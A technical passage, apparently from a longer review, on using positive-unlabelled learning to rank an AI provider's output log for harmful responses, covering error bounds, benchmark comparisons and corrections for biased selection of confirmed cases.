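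This difference comes from the proofs. √(1/n_P + 1/n_U) always lies between 1/√min(n_P, n_U) and √2 times that value, so the two expressions differ by a factor of at most about 1.4. Sakai and colleagues used the simpler one. Both imply that a very large log cannot make up for a shortage of confirmed cases, which fits one of Sakai and colleagues' experiments, in which increasing the unlabelled data to a million items, with 40 labelled positives, brought little or no improvement. Neither expression shows exactly where the real error stops falling.

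### Compared with verified benign outputs

Suppose reviewers spend half a day verifying 500 benign outputs. The provider could then use ordinary supervised training on these and the confirmed harmful outputs. The bound of Xie and colleagues also covers this case if 1 − π is replaced by 1 and n_U by n_N, the number of verified benign outputs. The square root in the bound is then 0.148. For the full log, the square root divided by 1 − π is 0.1416, about 5% lower. The log works almost as well as 5 million verified benign outputs would, because so few of its items are harmful.

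Setting the two bounds equal shows how many verified benign outputs are worth as much as an infinite log:

n_N = n_P / (1/(1 − π)² − 1).

The provider would need about 25,000 benign labels, or 25 days of reading, to match the log. With a filtered log in which one output in five is harmful, it would need only 89. The log is therefore most valuable as a substitute for benign labels when harm is rare, even though benign labels are also easiest to collect then.

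The provider could also compare the log with the verified benign outputs, but this adds little when harm is rare, because the two sets are then nearly alike. The risk in this comparison, R_NU, changes only π times as much as the true risk, so Xie and colleagues' bound must be divided by π, which multiplies the square root by 1,000. Even with an infinite log, the provider would need about 50 million verified benign outputs to match the bound it gets from its 50 confirmed cases. Sakai and colleagues' bound for this comparison also contains the factor 1/π.

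Adding R_PU and R_NU removes the factor but also combines their sampling errors. With an infinite log, 50 confirmed cases and 500 verified benign outputs, the relevant term in Xie and colleagues' bound is 0.141 + 0.045 = 0.186. Comparing the harmful and benign outputs directly gives 0.148. The direct comparison always gives the smaller bound here, because √a + √b is greater than √(a + b) for any positive a and b.

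Sakai and colleagues' second theorem covers a different mixture, a weighted average of the direct comparison and their corrected PU loss. The bound's sampling term rises from 0.1414 to 0.1417 as the weight moves from the direct comparison to the log. So neither bound shows that adding the log to a set of verified outputs improves the ranking. Both papers support that claim by analysing variance instead.

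### The condition for classification

For yes-or-no classification, Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, worked out when positive and unlabelled data should beat ordinary labels. They assume that π is known and that the loss is symmetric. Their two bounds on the excess error are proportional to

- π/√n_P + (1 − π)/√n_N with verified benign outputs, and
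- 2π/√n_P + 1/√n_U with the log.

The confirmed cases count twice in the second bound because the method also uses them to correct for the harmful outputs in the log. Subtracting π/√n_P from both expressions shows that the log gives the lower bound when

π/√n_P + 1/√n_U < (1 − π)/√n_N.

With 500 verified benign outputs, the left side is 0.0006 for the provider and the right side is 0.045. The log would keep its advantage until reviewers had verified about 2.9 million benign outputs, far more than the 25,000 found for ranking. The number is higher here because the error rate weights missed harm by only π, so the small number of confirmed cases hardly affects the bound.

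This advantage means little in practice, because at 95% confidence the bound for the log cannot fall below 0.2%, and a classifier that flags nothing has an error rate of 0.1%.

The condition is more informative when the classes are balanced. Niu and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 45 labelled positives, 5 labelled negatives and equal class shares. In this case, the condition predicts that positive and unlabelled data will do better than the labelled positives and negatives once there are more than 45 unlabelled items, and the measured error curves crossed close to that number. But five negatives is unusually few. If the labelled examples occur in their natural proportions, the condition can hold only when there are more than about 23 unlabelled items for every labelled positive.

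They also proved that if the unlabelled data is infinite, combining it with one of the labelled sets, either the positives or the negatives, gives a smaller upper bound on error than using the two labelled sets alone, except at one exact ratio of positives to negatives. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017) says the main condition shows when PU learning is "likely to outperform" ordinary learning. The experiments give some support for this, but the theorem compares only upper bounds.

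### When the log makes measurements steadier

A provider with verified benign outputs can estimate a ranker's error by comparing the confirmed harmful cases either with those outputs or with the log. If the second estimate is corrected with the right π, both are correct on average, and so is any weighted average of them. The provider can then choose the weight that makes the combined estimate vary least.

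Sakai and colleagues' third theorem gives conditions under which adding the log lowers the variance, for a fixed ranker and an infinite log. Write V_N for the variance of the direct estimate, V_U for that of the estimate from the log and C for their covariance. If the log's estimate has weight γ, the average has variance

(1 − γ)²V_N + γ²V_U + 2γ(1 − γ)C.

The theorem requires that V_N > C and that V_N + V_U > 2C, which holds unless the two estimates always differ by the same amount. If both conditions hold, a small enough weight on the log lowers the variance, and the best weight is (V_N − C)/(V_N + V_U − 2C).

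This algebra is sound, but Sakai and colleagues' variance formulas are wrong. They treat the pairs within each average as independent, which leaves out the covariance between pairs that share an output. Xie and colleagues' variance theorem has the same problem. If all the weight is on the comparisons that use the log, their formula gives a variance of zero, but 50 confirmed cases can't measure the AUC exactly, even with an infinite log.

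A corrected calculation still supports using the log. Let A be the variance, across harmful outputs, of the share of benign outputs that each one outranks. Let B be the variance, across benign outputs, of the share of harmful outputs that outrank each one. Then V_N is approximately A/n_P + B/n_N. When harm is rare and the log is infinite, V_U and C are both approximately A/n_P, so the condition V_N > C holds and the best weight on the log is close to 1. Using the log therefore removes the B/n_N term and leaves A/n_P.

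If A and B are both 0.15², the provider's standard error is 0.0222 with 500 verified benign outputs and 0.0212 with the log. The bound gave the same 5% gain.

The gain is larger when there are few benign labels. Sakai and colleagues measured it on Banana, a two-dimensional benchmark, testing each ranker on 10 positives, 10 negatives and 300 unlabelled items. If A and B are similar, the negatives account for about half of the variance in such a test. Adding the unlabelled items lowered the variance when 10% or 20% of items were positive, and did so for a narrower range of weights at 30%. Sakai and colleagues suggest using the lower-variance estimate to choose training settings, such as how strongly to penalise complex models.

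### Why the top of the list needs a larger log

The gain levels off at a few hundred log items because the AUC averages over all benign outputs. But the provider's team reads only the top 0.02% of the ranked log, which is 1,000 outputs. A sample of 500 log items contains, on average, 0.1 of these outputs.

Suppose one feature occurs in 0.01% of benign outputs and another in 0.1%, and both are equally common among harmful outputs. The first feature has a likelihood ratio ten times as high, so outputs with it should rank higher. In a sample of 500 log items, probably neither feature appears, so the sample doesn't show which is rarer. In the full log, they appear about 500 and 5,000 times. Accounting for this difference barely changes the AUC, because both features are rare among benign outputs, but it can greatly change which outputs the team reads.

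In their work on the partial AUC, Kumagai and colleagues derive a bound from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between a measured distribution of scores and the true one. For a single ranker at 95% confidence, it limits the error in the share of traffic above any cutoff to 6 percentage points with 500 log items and 0.06 points with 5 million. The real error is even smaller near the top of the list. About 1,000 items of the full log lie above the 0.02% cutoff, and random variation would change that number by only about 32.

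The confirmed cases are again the weaker part of the data. With 50 of them, the same inequality allows an error of up to 19 percentage points in the share of harmful outputs above a cutoff, and a larger log does not reduce it.

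## Benchmark experiments with randomly chosen positives

Researchers usually test a PU method on a dataset with complete labels. They hide the negative labels and a random selection of the positive ones, train with the labels that remain, and use the true labels to compute the AUC. The random-selection assumption therefore holds by construction. In these tests, rankers that ignored the class prior π did about as well as rankers corrected with its true value, and unlabelled data was a good substitute for labelled negatives. But about one in ten examples or more were positive, compared with one in a thousand in the provider's log.

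Bekker and Davis note that a fully labelled test set is convenient but conflicts with the reason for using PU learning, and call for benchmarks built from real PU data. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (2022) recommends repeating each test with different shares of the positives hidden, and comes with datasets in which that share runs from 5% to 95%. The provider has confirmed 50 of its 5,000 harmful outputs, so 99% are hidden, more than in any of these datasets.

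### Does correcting for the class prior help?

Sakai and colleagues compared their corrected method with the Yahoo group's ranking method, which treats unlabelled items as negative. They trained both on 100 labelled positives and 1,000 unlabelled items from each of eight public datasets, and averaged the AUC over 50 trials. The corrected method had to estimate π from the data.

| Dataset | Estimate of π (true value 0.1) | Corrected, π = 0.1 | Uncorrected, π = 0.1 | Corrected, π = 0.2 | Uncorrected, π = 0.2 |
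|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.15 | 0.954 | 0.885 | 0.950 | 0.859 |
| skin_nonskin | 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.862 | 0.998 | 0.738 |
| cod-rna | 0.32 | 0.981 | 0.628 | 0.976 | 0.594 |
| Magic | 0.34 | 0.874 | 0.828 | 0.864 | 0.819 |
| Image | 0.13 | 0.975 | 0.822 | 0.967 | 0.770 |
| Twonorm | 0.27 | 0.996 | 0.855 | 0.995 | 0.792 |
| Waveform | 0.31 | 0.966 | 0.739 | 0.963 | 0.595 |
| mushrooms | 0.19 | 0.998 | 0.939 | 0.996 | 0.847 |

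The corrected method scored higher in every comparison, and its average lead grew from 0.15 to 0.21 when π doubled. Sakai and colleagues attribute this to the bias from treating unlabelled items as negative. However, the two methods also used different losses, squared and hinge, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction. The estimates of π are also evidence against this explanation. They were about three times too high on cod-rna, Magic and Waveform, so the correction subtracted far too much there, yet the corrected method still reached 0.981 on cod-rna, where its lead was largest.

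In a cleaner comparison, Xie and Li trained three rankers on positives and unlabelled items, using 50 random splits of each of 20 datasets. The rankers were the Yahoo method, the corrected method with the true π supplied, and their own uncorrected method, which uses the same squared loss as the corrected one. The AUCs of the two squared-loss rankers differed by 0.01 or less on 18 datasets, and the uncorrected ranker's AUC was 0.002 higher on average. The Yahoo method's AUC was on average 0.04 lower than that of the uncorrected squared-loss ranker, although neither corrects for π. The choice of loss, or some other detail of training, therefore mattered more than the correction.

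Xie and Li count their method as best or tied for best on 17 datasets and the corrected method on 7. This count makes small differences look decisive, such as 0.996 against 0.993 on the breastw dataset. The datasets also provide fewer than 20 independent tests, because some of them overlap. House and vote have the same size, number of features and results, so they appear to be the same data, and german and credit-g are two versions of one set of German credit records.

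Correcting for π also takes time. Sakai and colleagues report that their method took almost twice as much computing time as the Yahoo method, including the time to estimate π. The squared loss itself takes little computation, because (1 − (s − u))² expands into terms that can be summed separately over the positives' scores s and the unlabelled items' scores u. For the provider, evaluating the loss would take about 5 million operations, one for each output, instead of the 250 million needed to go through every pair.

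### Unlabelled data with and without labelled negatives

Xie and Li also tested whether unlabelled data helps when some labelled negatives are available. They trained a supervised baseline ranker on only the labelled positives and negatives. They then trained a second ranker on the unlabelled items as well, using the identity in which π cancels. The last column of the table comes from the experiment described above, which had the same set-up but no labelled negatives.

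| Dataset | Labelled items only | Labelled and unlabelled | Positives and unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| clean1 | 0.760 | 0.777 | 0.796 |
| german | 0.683 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| haberman | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.555 |

Over all 20 datasets, adding unlabelled items raised the AUC by 0.017 on average and by 0.046 at most. The results also varied less between splits. On australian, for example, the standard deviation fell from 0.029 to 0.009. This is consistent with the variance argument, and it is better evidence for adding a log to verified outputs than the error bounds, which could not show any gain. On haberman, a dataset about survival after breast cancer surgery, every method's AUC stayed below 0.59, probably because the features contain too little information about survival for more data to help a linear ranker.

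The ranker without labelled negatives beat the supervised one on 18 of the 20 datasets, and by an average of 0.021 across all 20. On clean1 and german, it also beat the ranker that used all three kinds of data. These figures come from separate experiments, so the smaller differences mean little, but nothing in the figures suggests that a provider loses much by using its log instead of verified benign outputs.

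To see whether the rankers approach full supervision, Xie and Li increased the training set to between 300 and 400 items on three datasets, always with 10% of the items labelled. They measured AUC, and also the cosine similarity between each ranker's weights and those of a ranker trained on all the data, fully labelled. A similarity of 1 means that two linear rankers put all items in the same order. As the training set grew, the rankers came closer to full supervision on both measures, though the one without labelled negatives did so more slowly. But the number of labelled positives grew along with the unlabelled items, so these results do not show how well a ranker would do with a larger log and a fixed set of 50 confirmed cases.

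Methods that assume similar items share a label sometimes did better. Sakai and colleagues tested a method that combines labelled items of both classes with 1,000 unlabelled ones on 15 datasets, using 50 or 100 labels and a π of 0.1 or 0.2. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of the 60 cases. SSRankBoost, an older method that uses each item's nearest neighbours, was best or tied in 24. It beat Sakai and colleagues' method in all eight cases on SUSY, a particle physics dataset, and covtype, which describes forest cover. On SUSY, with 100 labels and π at 0.1, SSRankBoost scored 0.734 and their method scored 0.654. The assumption evidently helped on some of their datasets, though they consider it rarely satisfied.

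### Dropping the most suspicious items

Xie and colleagues tested a variant meant to be less affected by positives hidden among the unlabelled items. During training, it repeatedly drops the items with the largest losses, which are the lowest-scoring labelled positives and the highest-scoring unlabelled items. A high-scoring unlabelled item may be a hidden positive, and training on it as a negative would push its score down.

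The experiments used four image datasets, with tasks such as telling animals from other objects, and each experiment was repeated ten times. Positives made up 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and 5% or 10% of the data was labelled. The variant had the highest AUC in all 24 combinations. The table gives some of the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

| π | Labelled share | Corrected for π | Uncorrected | Uncorrected, with dropping |
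|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.626 | 0.569 | 0.766 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.817 | 0.814 | 0.867 |
| 0.4 | 5% | 0.518 | 0.519 | 0.654 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.769 |

Across the four datasets, dropping items raised the uncorrected ranker's AUC by 0.12 on average at the lower labelled share and by 0.03 at the higher one. The number of labels mattered even more. At π = 0.2, halving the labelled share lowered the uncorrected ranker's AUC by 0.245 on CIFAR-10. The correction made no consistent difference here either, even with 40% positives.

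Xie and colleagues also experimented on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more kinds of object, by mixing known amounts of each class into the other. Dropping items made almost no difference when the classes were clean, and helped more as contamination increased. Dropping worked best when the share dropped was close to the true share of contamination, so the method again requires some knowledge of π. If the share is unknown, they advise overestimating it.

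That advice suits their data better than the provider's. If the provider dropped the top-scoring 1% of its log, it would lose 50,000 outputs, of which at most 5,000 are harmful. The other 45,000 or more would be the benign outputs that look most like harmful ones, which the ranker most needs to learn to place lower. Only one output in a thousand in the provider's log is harmful, so by their results there is little to gain from cleaning it.

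### Choosing a model without labelled negatives

The experiments above date from 2017 to 2023. More recently, Wang and colleagues trained 17 PU algorithms under one protocol. None of the 17 optimises the AUC directly, so the study cannot settle whether a ranking loss needs correcting. It does test how to choose among trained models, a step all these methods require.

Training produces many candidate models to choose from, because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate and on when training stops. Sakai and colleagues chose settings using only positives and unlabelled items, but many later papers used a validation set with labelled negatives, which a provider with only positives and unlabelled logs does not have. Wang and colleagues criticise PU-Bench, a benchmark developed at the same time as theirs, for also using labelled negatives in validation.

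They compared three rules for picking a model:

- the highest PU AUC, which does not require π;
- the highest proxy accuracy, an estimate of accuracy from positives and unlabelled items that does require π;
- the highest true accuracy, which requires all the labels and serves only as a reference.

The experiments used two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and two sets of handwritten or printed characters. Each algorithm was run with ten random settings on each of three random splits of the data. Half of the classes in each dataset counted as positive, and 30% of the positives had labels. The classes were grouped in two ways. In CIFAR-10's first grouping, the positives were vehicles and birds, and the negatives were the other animals. In the second, the positives were birds, cats, dogs, horses and trucks, and the negatives included deer, ships and aeroplanes.

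The table gives the method with the highest test AUC under each rule. Dist-PU trains a classifier so that the share of items it predicts to be positive matches π. CVIR estimates π and leaves the most suspicious unlabelled items out of training. GLWS alternates between estimating the missing labels and retraining.

| Data | Chosen by PU AUC | Chosen by proxy accuracy | Chosen by true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
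| CIFAR-10, first grouping | Dist-PU, 0.946 | Dist-PU, 0.949 | Dist-PU, 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10, second grouping | GLWS, 0.881 | CVIR, 0.881 | CVIR, 0.887 |
| ImageNette, first grouping | CVIR, 0.883 | CVIR, 0.880 | CVIR, 0.893 |
| ImageNette, second grouping | GLWS, 0.866 | CVIR, 0.858 | CVIR, 0.872 |

The selection rule changed the winner in two of the four rows, but the margins were small. Selecting by PU AUC, which needs no labelled negatives, gave a best AUC within 0.01 of selecting by the true labels. How the classes were grouped mattered much more. Dist-PU won on the first grouping of CIFAR-10 but fell to 0.825 on the second, where the positives have less in common. Harmful outputs also vary widely, from insults to weapons advice.

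The choice of selection rule could greatly affect an individual method's results. On the first grouping of ImageNette, the VPU algorithm had a test AUC of 0.612 when its model was selected by proxy accuracy, 0.738 by true accuracy and 0.824 by PU AUC. At its default cutoff, the model with the best AUC flagged fewer than one positive in a thousand, which made it useless as a yes-or-no classifier. This would not matter to a team that reads the thousand highest-ranked outputs, however low their scores.

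Selecting models by PU AUC sometimes gave poor results. For the algorithm Holistic-PU on the first grouping of CIFAR-10, it led to a model with an AUC of 0.695, while selecting by true accuracy led to one with an AUC of 0.906. The PU AUCs of these two models should differ by about 0.12, so sampling error could explain the poor choice only if the validation set was tiny. PUSB's AUC figures are also unreliable. On CIFAR-10, its AUC equals its accuracy to the last digit, which happens when someone computes the AUC on a balanced test set from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores.

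### How the sampling scheme changes the winner

Wang and colleagues drew the labelled positives from the same pool as the unlabelled items, which is the one-log scheme. When half of the items are positive and 30% of those are labelled, removing the labelled ones lowers the positive share of the remaining items to 41%. Six of the 17 algorithms assume it is still 50%. To correct this, Wang and colleagues put the labelled positives back among the unlabelled items during training.

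This changed the order of the methods. With models chosen by PU AUC, Dist-PU rose from eleventh to first on the first grouping of CIFAR-10, with its AUC increasing from 0.919 to 0.946. On one of the character datasets, the convex method from 2015 rose from tenth to first, from 0.883 to 0.973. Earlier comparisons that ignored the mismatch may have ranked such methods far too low.

Wang and colleagues write that the adjustment consistently improves classification, but it did not always improve the ranking. On the first grouping of ImageNette, it lowered the AUC of three of the six methods, including Dist-PU's, which fell from 0.832 to 0.778. The mismatch is negligible for the provider anyway, because it has confirmed so few of its harmful outputs.

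### Class priors far above those of AI traffic

The 1,000 unlabelled items in Sakai and colleagues' experiments contained about 100 or 200 positives, whereas at the provider's class prior they would contain one. Much of what these studies tested, including the correction for π and the dropping of suspicious items, deals with positives in the unlabelled set, so it matters less when harm is rare.

In other respects the benchmarks are easier than the provider's task. Wang and colleagues' rankers had up to 3,000 labelled positives on CIFAR-10, while the provider has 50, and the results at low labelled shares suggest that this difference matters. The datasets are also too small to measure what reviewers would see. The provider's team reads the top 0.02%, which would be four images in their 20,000-image version of CIFAR-10, and an AUC averaged over the whole set barely depends on which four those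 are.

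## When the confirmed cases are not a random sample

The benchmark experiments drew their labelled positives at random, but a provider's confirmed cases come from complaints, monitors and reviews, which catch some kinds of harm more often than others. A ranker trained on these cases scores each output by the probability that it is harmful times the probability that it would be caught if it were. The ranking therefore partly reflects what gets caught, and a larger log does not correct this. The ranking is still right if the kinds of output most likely to be harmful are also the kinds most likely to become confirmed cases. Otherwise, the provider needs outside information about what its labelling misses.

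### What the ranker learns

Let η(x) be the probability that an output with features x is harmful. An output becomes a confirmed case only if it is harmful and someone catches it, so

Pr(confirmed | x) = e(x) · η(x).

*Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (Coudray, Keribin and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to explain why a classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled items estimates the wrong quantity. A PU ranker has the same problem, because an ideal one sorts outputs by the ratio of their frequency among the confirmed cases to their frequency in the log. That ratio is proportional to e(x)η(x) in the two-sample scheme and to e(x)η(x)/(1 − e(x)η(x)) in the one-log scheme, and both expressions give the same order.

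Suppose an earlier filter has left a log of 3,000 outputs, with 1,000 in each of three groups that the ranker can tell apart.

| Group | Share harmful | Propensity e | Product | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 |
| B | 90% | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9 |
| C | 5% | 0.2 | 0.01 | 10 |

Group B might be medical answers with wrong doses, which few users notice. The best order is B, A, C, with an AUC of 0.878. The ranker learns A, C, B, which puts the most harmful group last and has an AUC of 0.322, worse than guessing. With the learned order, a team finds 500 harmful outputs in the top 1,000 instead of 900, and 550 in the top 2,000 instead of 1,400. The team can't detect this from the PU AUC, which is higher for the learned order (0.755) than for the best one (0.497).

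### Why a larger log does not help

With 1,000 outputs per group, B and C have about 9 and 10 confirmed cases, and B still comes out ahead of C, the correct order, in roughly a third of samples by chance. With 100,000 per group, B comes out ahead in fewer than one sample in a hundred, so more data makes the wrong order more likely.

A cleverer algorithm would not help either, because the same data fit a completely different explanation:

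| Group | Share harmful and propensity, as above | Alternative share and propensity | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 0.2 | 10%, 1 | 100 |
| B | 90%, 0.01 | 0.9%, 1 | 9 |
| C | 5%, 0.2 | 1%, 1 | 10 |

In the alternative, staff have caught every harmful output, and the right order is A, C, B. Neither the confirmed cases nor the log can distinguish the two scenarios. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out more generally that if any item can have any propensity, the data can't separate rare harm from rare labelling for any individual item. Because the propensity is constant when staff catch every harmful output, the data could never refute random selection without further assumptions.

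If the propensity of group B were zero, like that of the unreported medical errors in the earlier example, the data would look the same whether 90% of the group was harmful or none. The error bound of Coudray and colleagues shows how learning gets harder as this point approaches. They assume that the learner knows the propensity of each labelled item and that no propensity is below e_m. The excess classification error is then at most a constant times

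√(V / (n · e_m)),

where n is the number of items, labelled and unlabelled, and V again measures the flexibility of the classifiers. Lowering e_m from 0.2 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by about 4.5, and it has no limit as e_m goes to zero. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so in the worst case no other method does much better. A faster rate, roughly proportional to 1/(n · e_m), applies if no item's probability of being positive is close to one half, but group A is exactly there. These results are about yes-or-no errors, not rankings.

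In this example, the provider could get the outside information it needs with little effort if it knew to check group B, but knowing that is the difficult part. Anyone able to recognise the harm would find about 18 harmful outputs in a random sample of 20 from that group.

### When labelling keeps the order of harm

If e(x) is a constant c, the product is c · η(x) and the ranking is right. Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, need less than this. They assume that labelling preserves the order of harm, meaning that whenever η(x) > η(x′),

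e(x) · η(x) > e(x′) · η(x′).

The ranking stays correct even if the propensity falls as harm rises, as long as it falls by a smaller factor than harm increases. Group B is 1.8 times as harmful as group A, so it would rank above A if its propensity were more than 0.111, just over half of A's. To rank above group C, it would need a propensity above 0.0111, slightly higher than its current one.

Their method learns a score that puts cases in the correct order, then sets a threshold to turn the score into a classifier. A review team doesn't need the threshold, and an ordinary PU ranker already targets the correct order under this assumption.

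The assumption holds whenever people are more likely to catch the kinds of output that are more likely to be harmful, since e(x) then rises with η(x). Bekker and colleagues mention this as a common source of bias, because the labelled examples may be the more obvious positives. The assumption can fail when labelling depends on something unrelated to harm. Bekker and Davis give the example of sponsored search results, where a click depends partly on an ad's position on the page. Similarly, the provider might miss harmful outputs in a language that few of its reviewers read.

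Classifying outputs as harmful or not requires a much stronger condition than ranking them. Coudray and colleagues cite a result that treating unlabelled items as negative gives the right classifier if the propensity e(x) is at least 1/(2η(x)) wherever η(x) is at least one half. This would require a propensity of at least 0.56 in group B and of 1 in group A.

Even for rankings, preserving the order gives a weaker guarantee than random selection. Lei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Soft Label PU Learning* that preserving the order ensures only that a ranking with the best possible PU AUC also has the best true AUC. A gain in PU AUC that falls short of the best possible may not improve true AUC. The next table shows the difference for four ways of ranking the three groups. The propensity is 0.2 except where a column gives another value for group B.

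| Ranking | True AUC | PU AUC, all at 0.2 | PU AUC, B at 0.12 | PU AUC, B at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 0.878 | 0.695 | 0.650 | 0.497 |
| B, then A and C tied | 0.778 | 0.644 | 0.581 | 0.371 |
| A, B, C | 0.700 | 0.603 | 0.638 | 0.752 |
| A, C, B | 0.322 | 0.408 | 0.488 | 0.755 |

With group B at 0.12, labelling preserves the order, and the best ranking has the highest PU AUC. But a provider using PU AUC to choose between the two middle rankings would pick A, B, C, the worse of the two. This matters because a ranker trained on 50 cases will not be the best possible one.

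Lei and colleagues also allow the order to hold only approximately. If the probability of a label strays by at most ε from an increasing function of η, the ranking with the best PU AUC falls short of the best true AUC by at most

8Mε² / (πC²),

where C is the smallest slope of that function and M limits how many items can have similar values of η. Small departures therefore do little damage. But the bound has the class prior π in its denominator, so other things being equal it is 200 times looser at π = 0.001 than at π = 0.2.

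### Weighting confirmed cases by their propensity

If the provider knows the propensities, it can correct the bias. Bekker and colleagues reason that a labelled item with propensity e stands for 1/e positives, of which 1/e − 1 went unlabelled. In the example, each confirmed case in groups A and C counts as 5 harmful outputs, and each one in group B counts as 100. The resulting totals of 500, 900 and 50 match the true numbers.

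For classification, their method gives each labelled item a weight of 1/e as a positive and adds a copy as a negative with weight 1 − 1/e, which is below zero. The copy offsets the hidden positives that were counted as negatives. A ranker needs only the 1/e weights on its confirmed cases. Only their relative size matters, because multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the order of rankers. *PUe* (2026) divides the weights by their total, which cancels any common factor.

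The correction makes the result depend on very few cases. Group B's estimate of 900 comes from 9 confirmed cases and has a standard error of about 300. If A's estimate is 500, B needs at least 6 confirmed cases to rank first, and it will have 5 or fewer about one time in nine.

Errors in the propensities matter too. If ê is the estimate of e, the bias in Bekker and colleagues' estimated error is proportional to 1 − e/ê for each positive item. This factor is 0.5 when ê is double the true value and −1 when it is half, so underestimates do more damage. An overestimate can still make the ranking wrong. In the example, if the provider takes group B's propensity to be 0.02 instead of 0.01, it estimates 450 harmful outputs there and ranks B below A.

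### Estimating the propensities

Since the data cannot determine an unrestricted e(x), Bekker and colleagues assume that it depends on only some of the features, which they call propensity attributes. Suppose users of the provider's chat app can report outputs with one click, while business customers have to write an email. If only the channel affects the propensity, then e is constant within each channel, and the provider can treat each channel as a separate PU problem with random selection. It still needs an assumption to find each constant, for example that some kinds of output are always harmful.

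Splitting the data like this wastes information when there are many attributes, so they also propose an iterative method. It fits one model f(x) for harm and another, e(x), for the propensity, and uses both to estimate the probability that an unlabelled item is positive:

f(x)(1 − e(x)) / (1 − f(x)e(x)).

It then refits both models with these probabilities as weights and repeats. If both models were correct, an unlabelled output would have a 90% chance of being harmful in group B, 44% in group A and 4% in group C.

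Bekker and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of text, images and tables, adding artificial attributes that controlled which positives got labels. Across the datasets, the method ranked significantly higher on AUC than methods that assume the labelled positives are a random sample. They also call its propensity estimates very accurate, because the mean squared error was below 0.1 on all but one dataset. That is a weak standard, since the true propensities lay between 0.2 and 0.8 and guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of at most 0.09. Many of the errors were close to zero, which is better evidence of accuracy.

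These tests were also easier than the provider's task. The method was given the attributes that affected labelling, and every positive had at least a 20% chance of being labelled, whereas the provider has confirmed 1% of its harmful outputs. At least 11% of the items in every dataset were positive.

### Using confidence scores

*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* argues that existing methods either have to estimate propensities or restrict the labelling mechanism too much. The 2026 method of Kumagai and colleagues avoids both problems by using a confidence score for each confirmed case, and it needs no scores for the unlabelled log. Ideally, the confidence r(x) equals η(x), the probability that an output with features x is harmful.

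The method rearranges the formula for the probability of confirmation. Write u(x) for Pr(confirmed | x). Since u(x) = e(x)η(x), the weight that corrects the bias is

1/e(x) = η(x) / u(x).

The provider can estimate u(x) by training a classifier to separate the confirmed cases from the log, and the confidence score supplies η(x). It then trains the ranker to minimise the average, over pairs of a confirmed case x and a random output x′ from all traffic, of

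(r(x) / û(x)) · ℓ(s(x) − s(x′)),

where s is the ranker's score, û the estimate of u and ℓ the sigmoid loss. The class prior and the overall labelling rate affect only constants, so the provider needs neither. In the example, the weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for group A, 0.9/0.009 = 100 for group B and 0.05/0.01 = 5 for group C, the same as the inverse propensities. If the confirmed cases and the log are separate samples, the data cannot reveal u(x), and a ratio of densities, p(x | confirmed)/p(x), takes its place.

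The confidence scores do not have to be accurate probabilities. Outputs with features x appear among the confirmed cases in proportion to u(x) times their frequency in the traffic. Weighting them by r(x)/u(x) cancels u(x) and leaves r(x) times their frequency. An ideal ranker that compares these weighted cases with all traffic therefore sorts outputs by r(x), which gives the same order as η(x) if r(x) is a strictly increasing function of η(x). For instance, squaring the scores in the example gives 0.25, 0.81 and 0.0025, and the best order is still B, A, C. As with order-preserving labelling, this guarantee covers only the ideal ranker.

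By the same argument, with unlimited data the ranker learns whatever order the confidence scores give, so if they put group C above group B, the ranker will too. If every confirmed case has a confidence of 1, each group in the example gets a weighted total of 1,000 and all three tie. The ranker can then only separate kinds of output that are sometimes harmful from kinds that never are.

Errors in û can also change the ranking. Kumagai and colleagues show that if û is always within a fraction ρ of the true value, two outputs can swap places only if the ratio of their probabilities of harm is at most (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.5, this limit is 3, so groups A and B could swap but A and C could not.

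Very small values of û make the weights extremely large, so in their experiments they round anything below 0.01 up to 0.01. Varying this floor between 0.001 and 0.1 changed the AUC by at most 0.015. But between 0.5% and 2% of their training items were labelled positives, compared with one in 100,000 for the provider. Nearly all of the provider's outputs would have a û below the floor, so every confirmed case would have the same denominator, which would remove the correction for the propensity. The density-ratio version avoids this problem because the ratio does not shrink as confirmed cases become rarer, though 50 cases are very few for estimating it.

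### How well the method works

The main experiments used 5,000 training items from each of six datasets. Between 5% and 20% of the items were positives, and a tenth of those were labelled, which gave 25 to 100 labelled positives. Some kinds of positive were more likely to be labelled than others. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the odd digits were the positives. 90% of the labelled ones were 1s, 3s and 5s and the rest were 7s and 9s, so a 1 was about six times as likely to be labelled as a 7. The confidence scores came from a classifier trained on 10,000 other items, all labelled. In two further datasets, marked H, each image's score came from the labels of about 50 or 67 people.

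The table gives the average AUC. The uncorrected ranker is the PU ranker that assumes random selection, and the order-preserving method comes from Kato, Teshima and Honda.

| Dataset | With confidence | All confidences set to 1 | Uncorrected | Order-preserving | Unlabelled treated as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.883 | 0.884 | 0.858 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.917 |
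| SVHN | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.597 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.864 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.844 | 0.801 |
| Diabetes | 0.734 | 0.693 | 0.717 | 0.723 | 0.736 |
| Blood | 0.551 | 0.529 | 0.540 | 0.545 | 0.541 |
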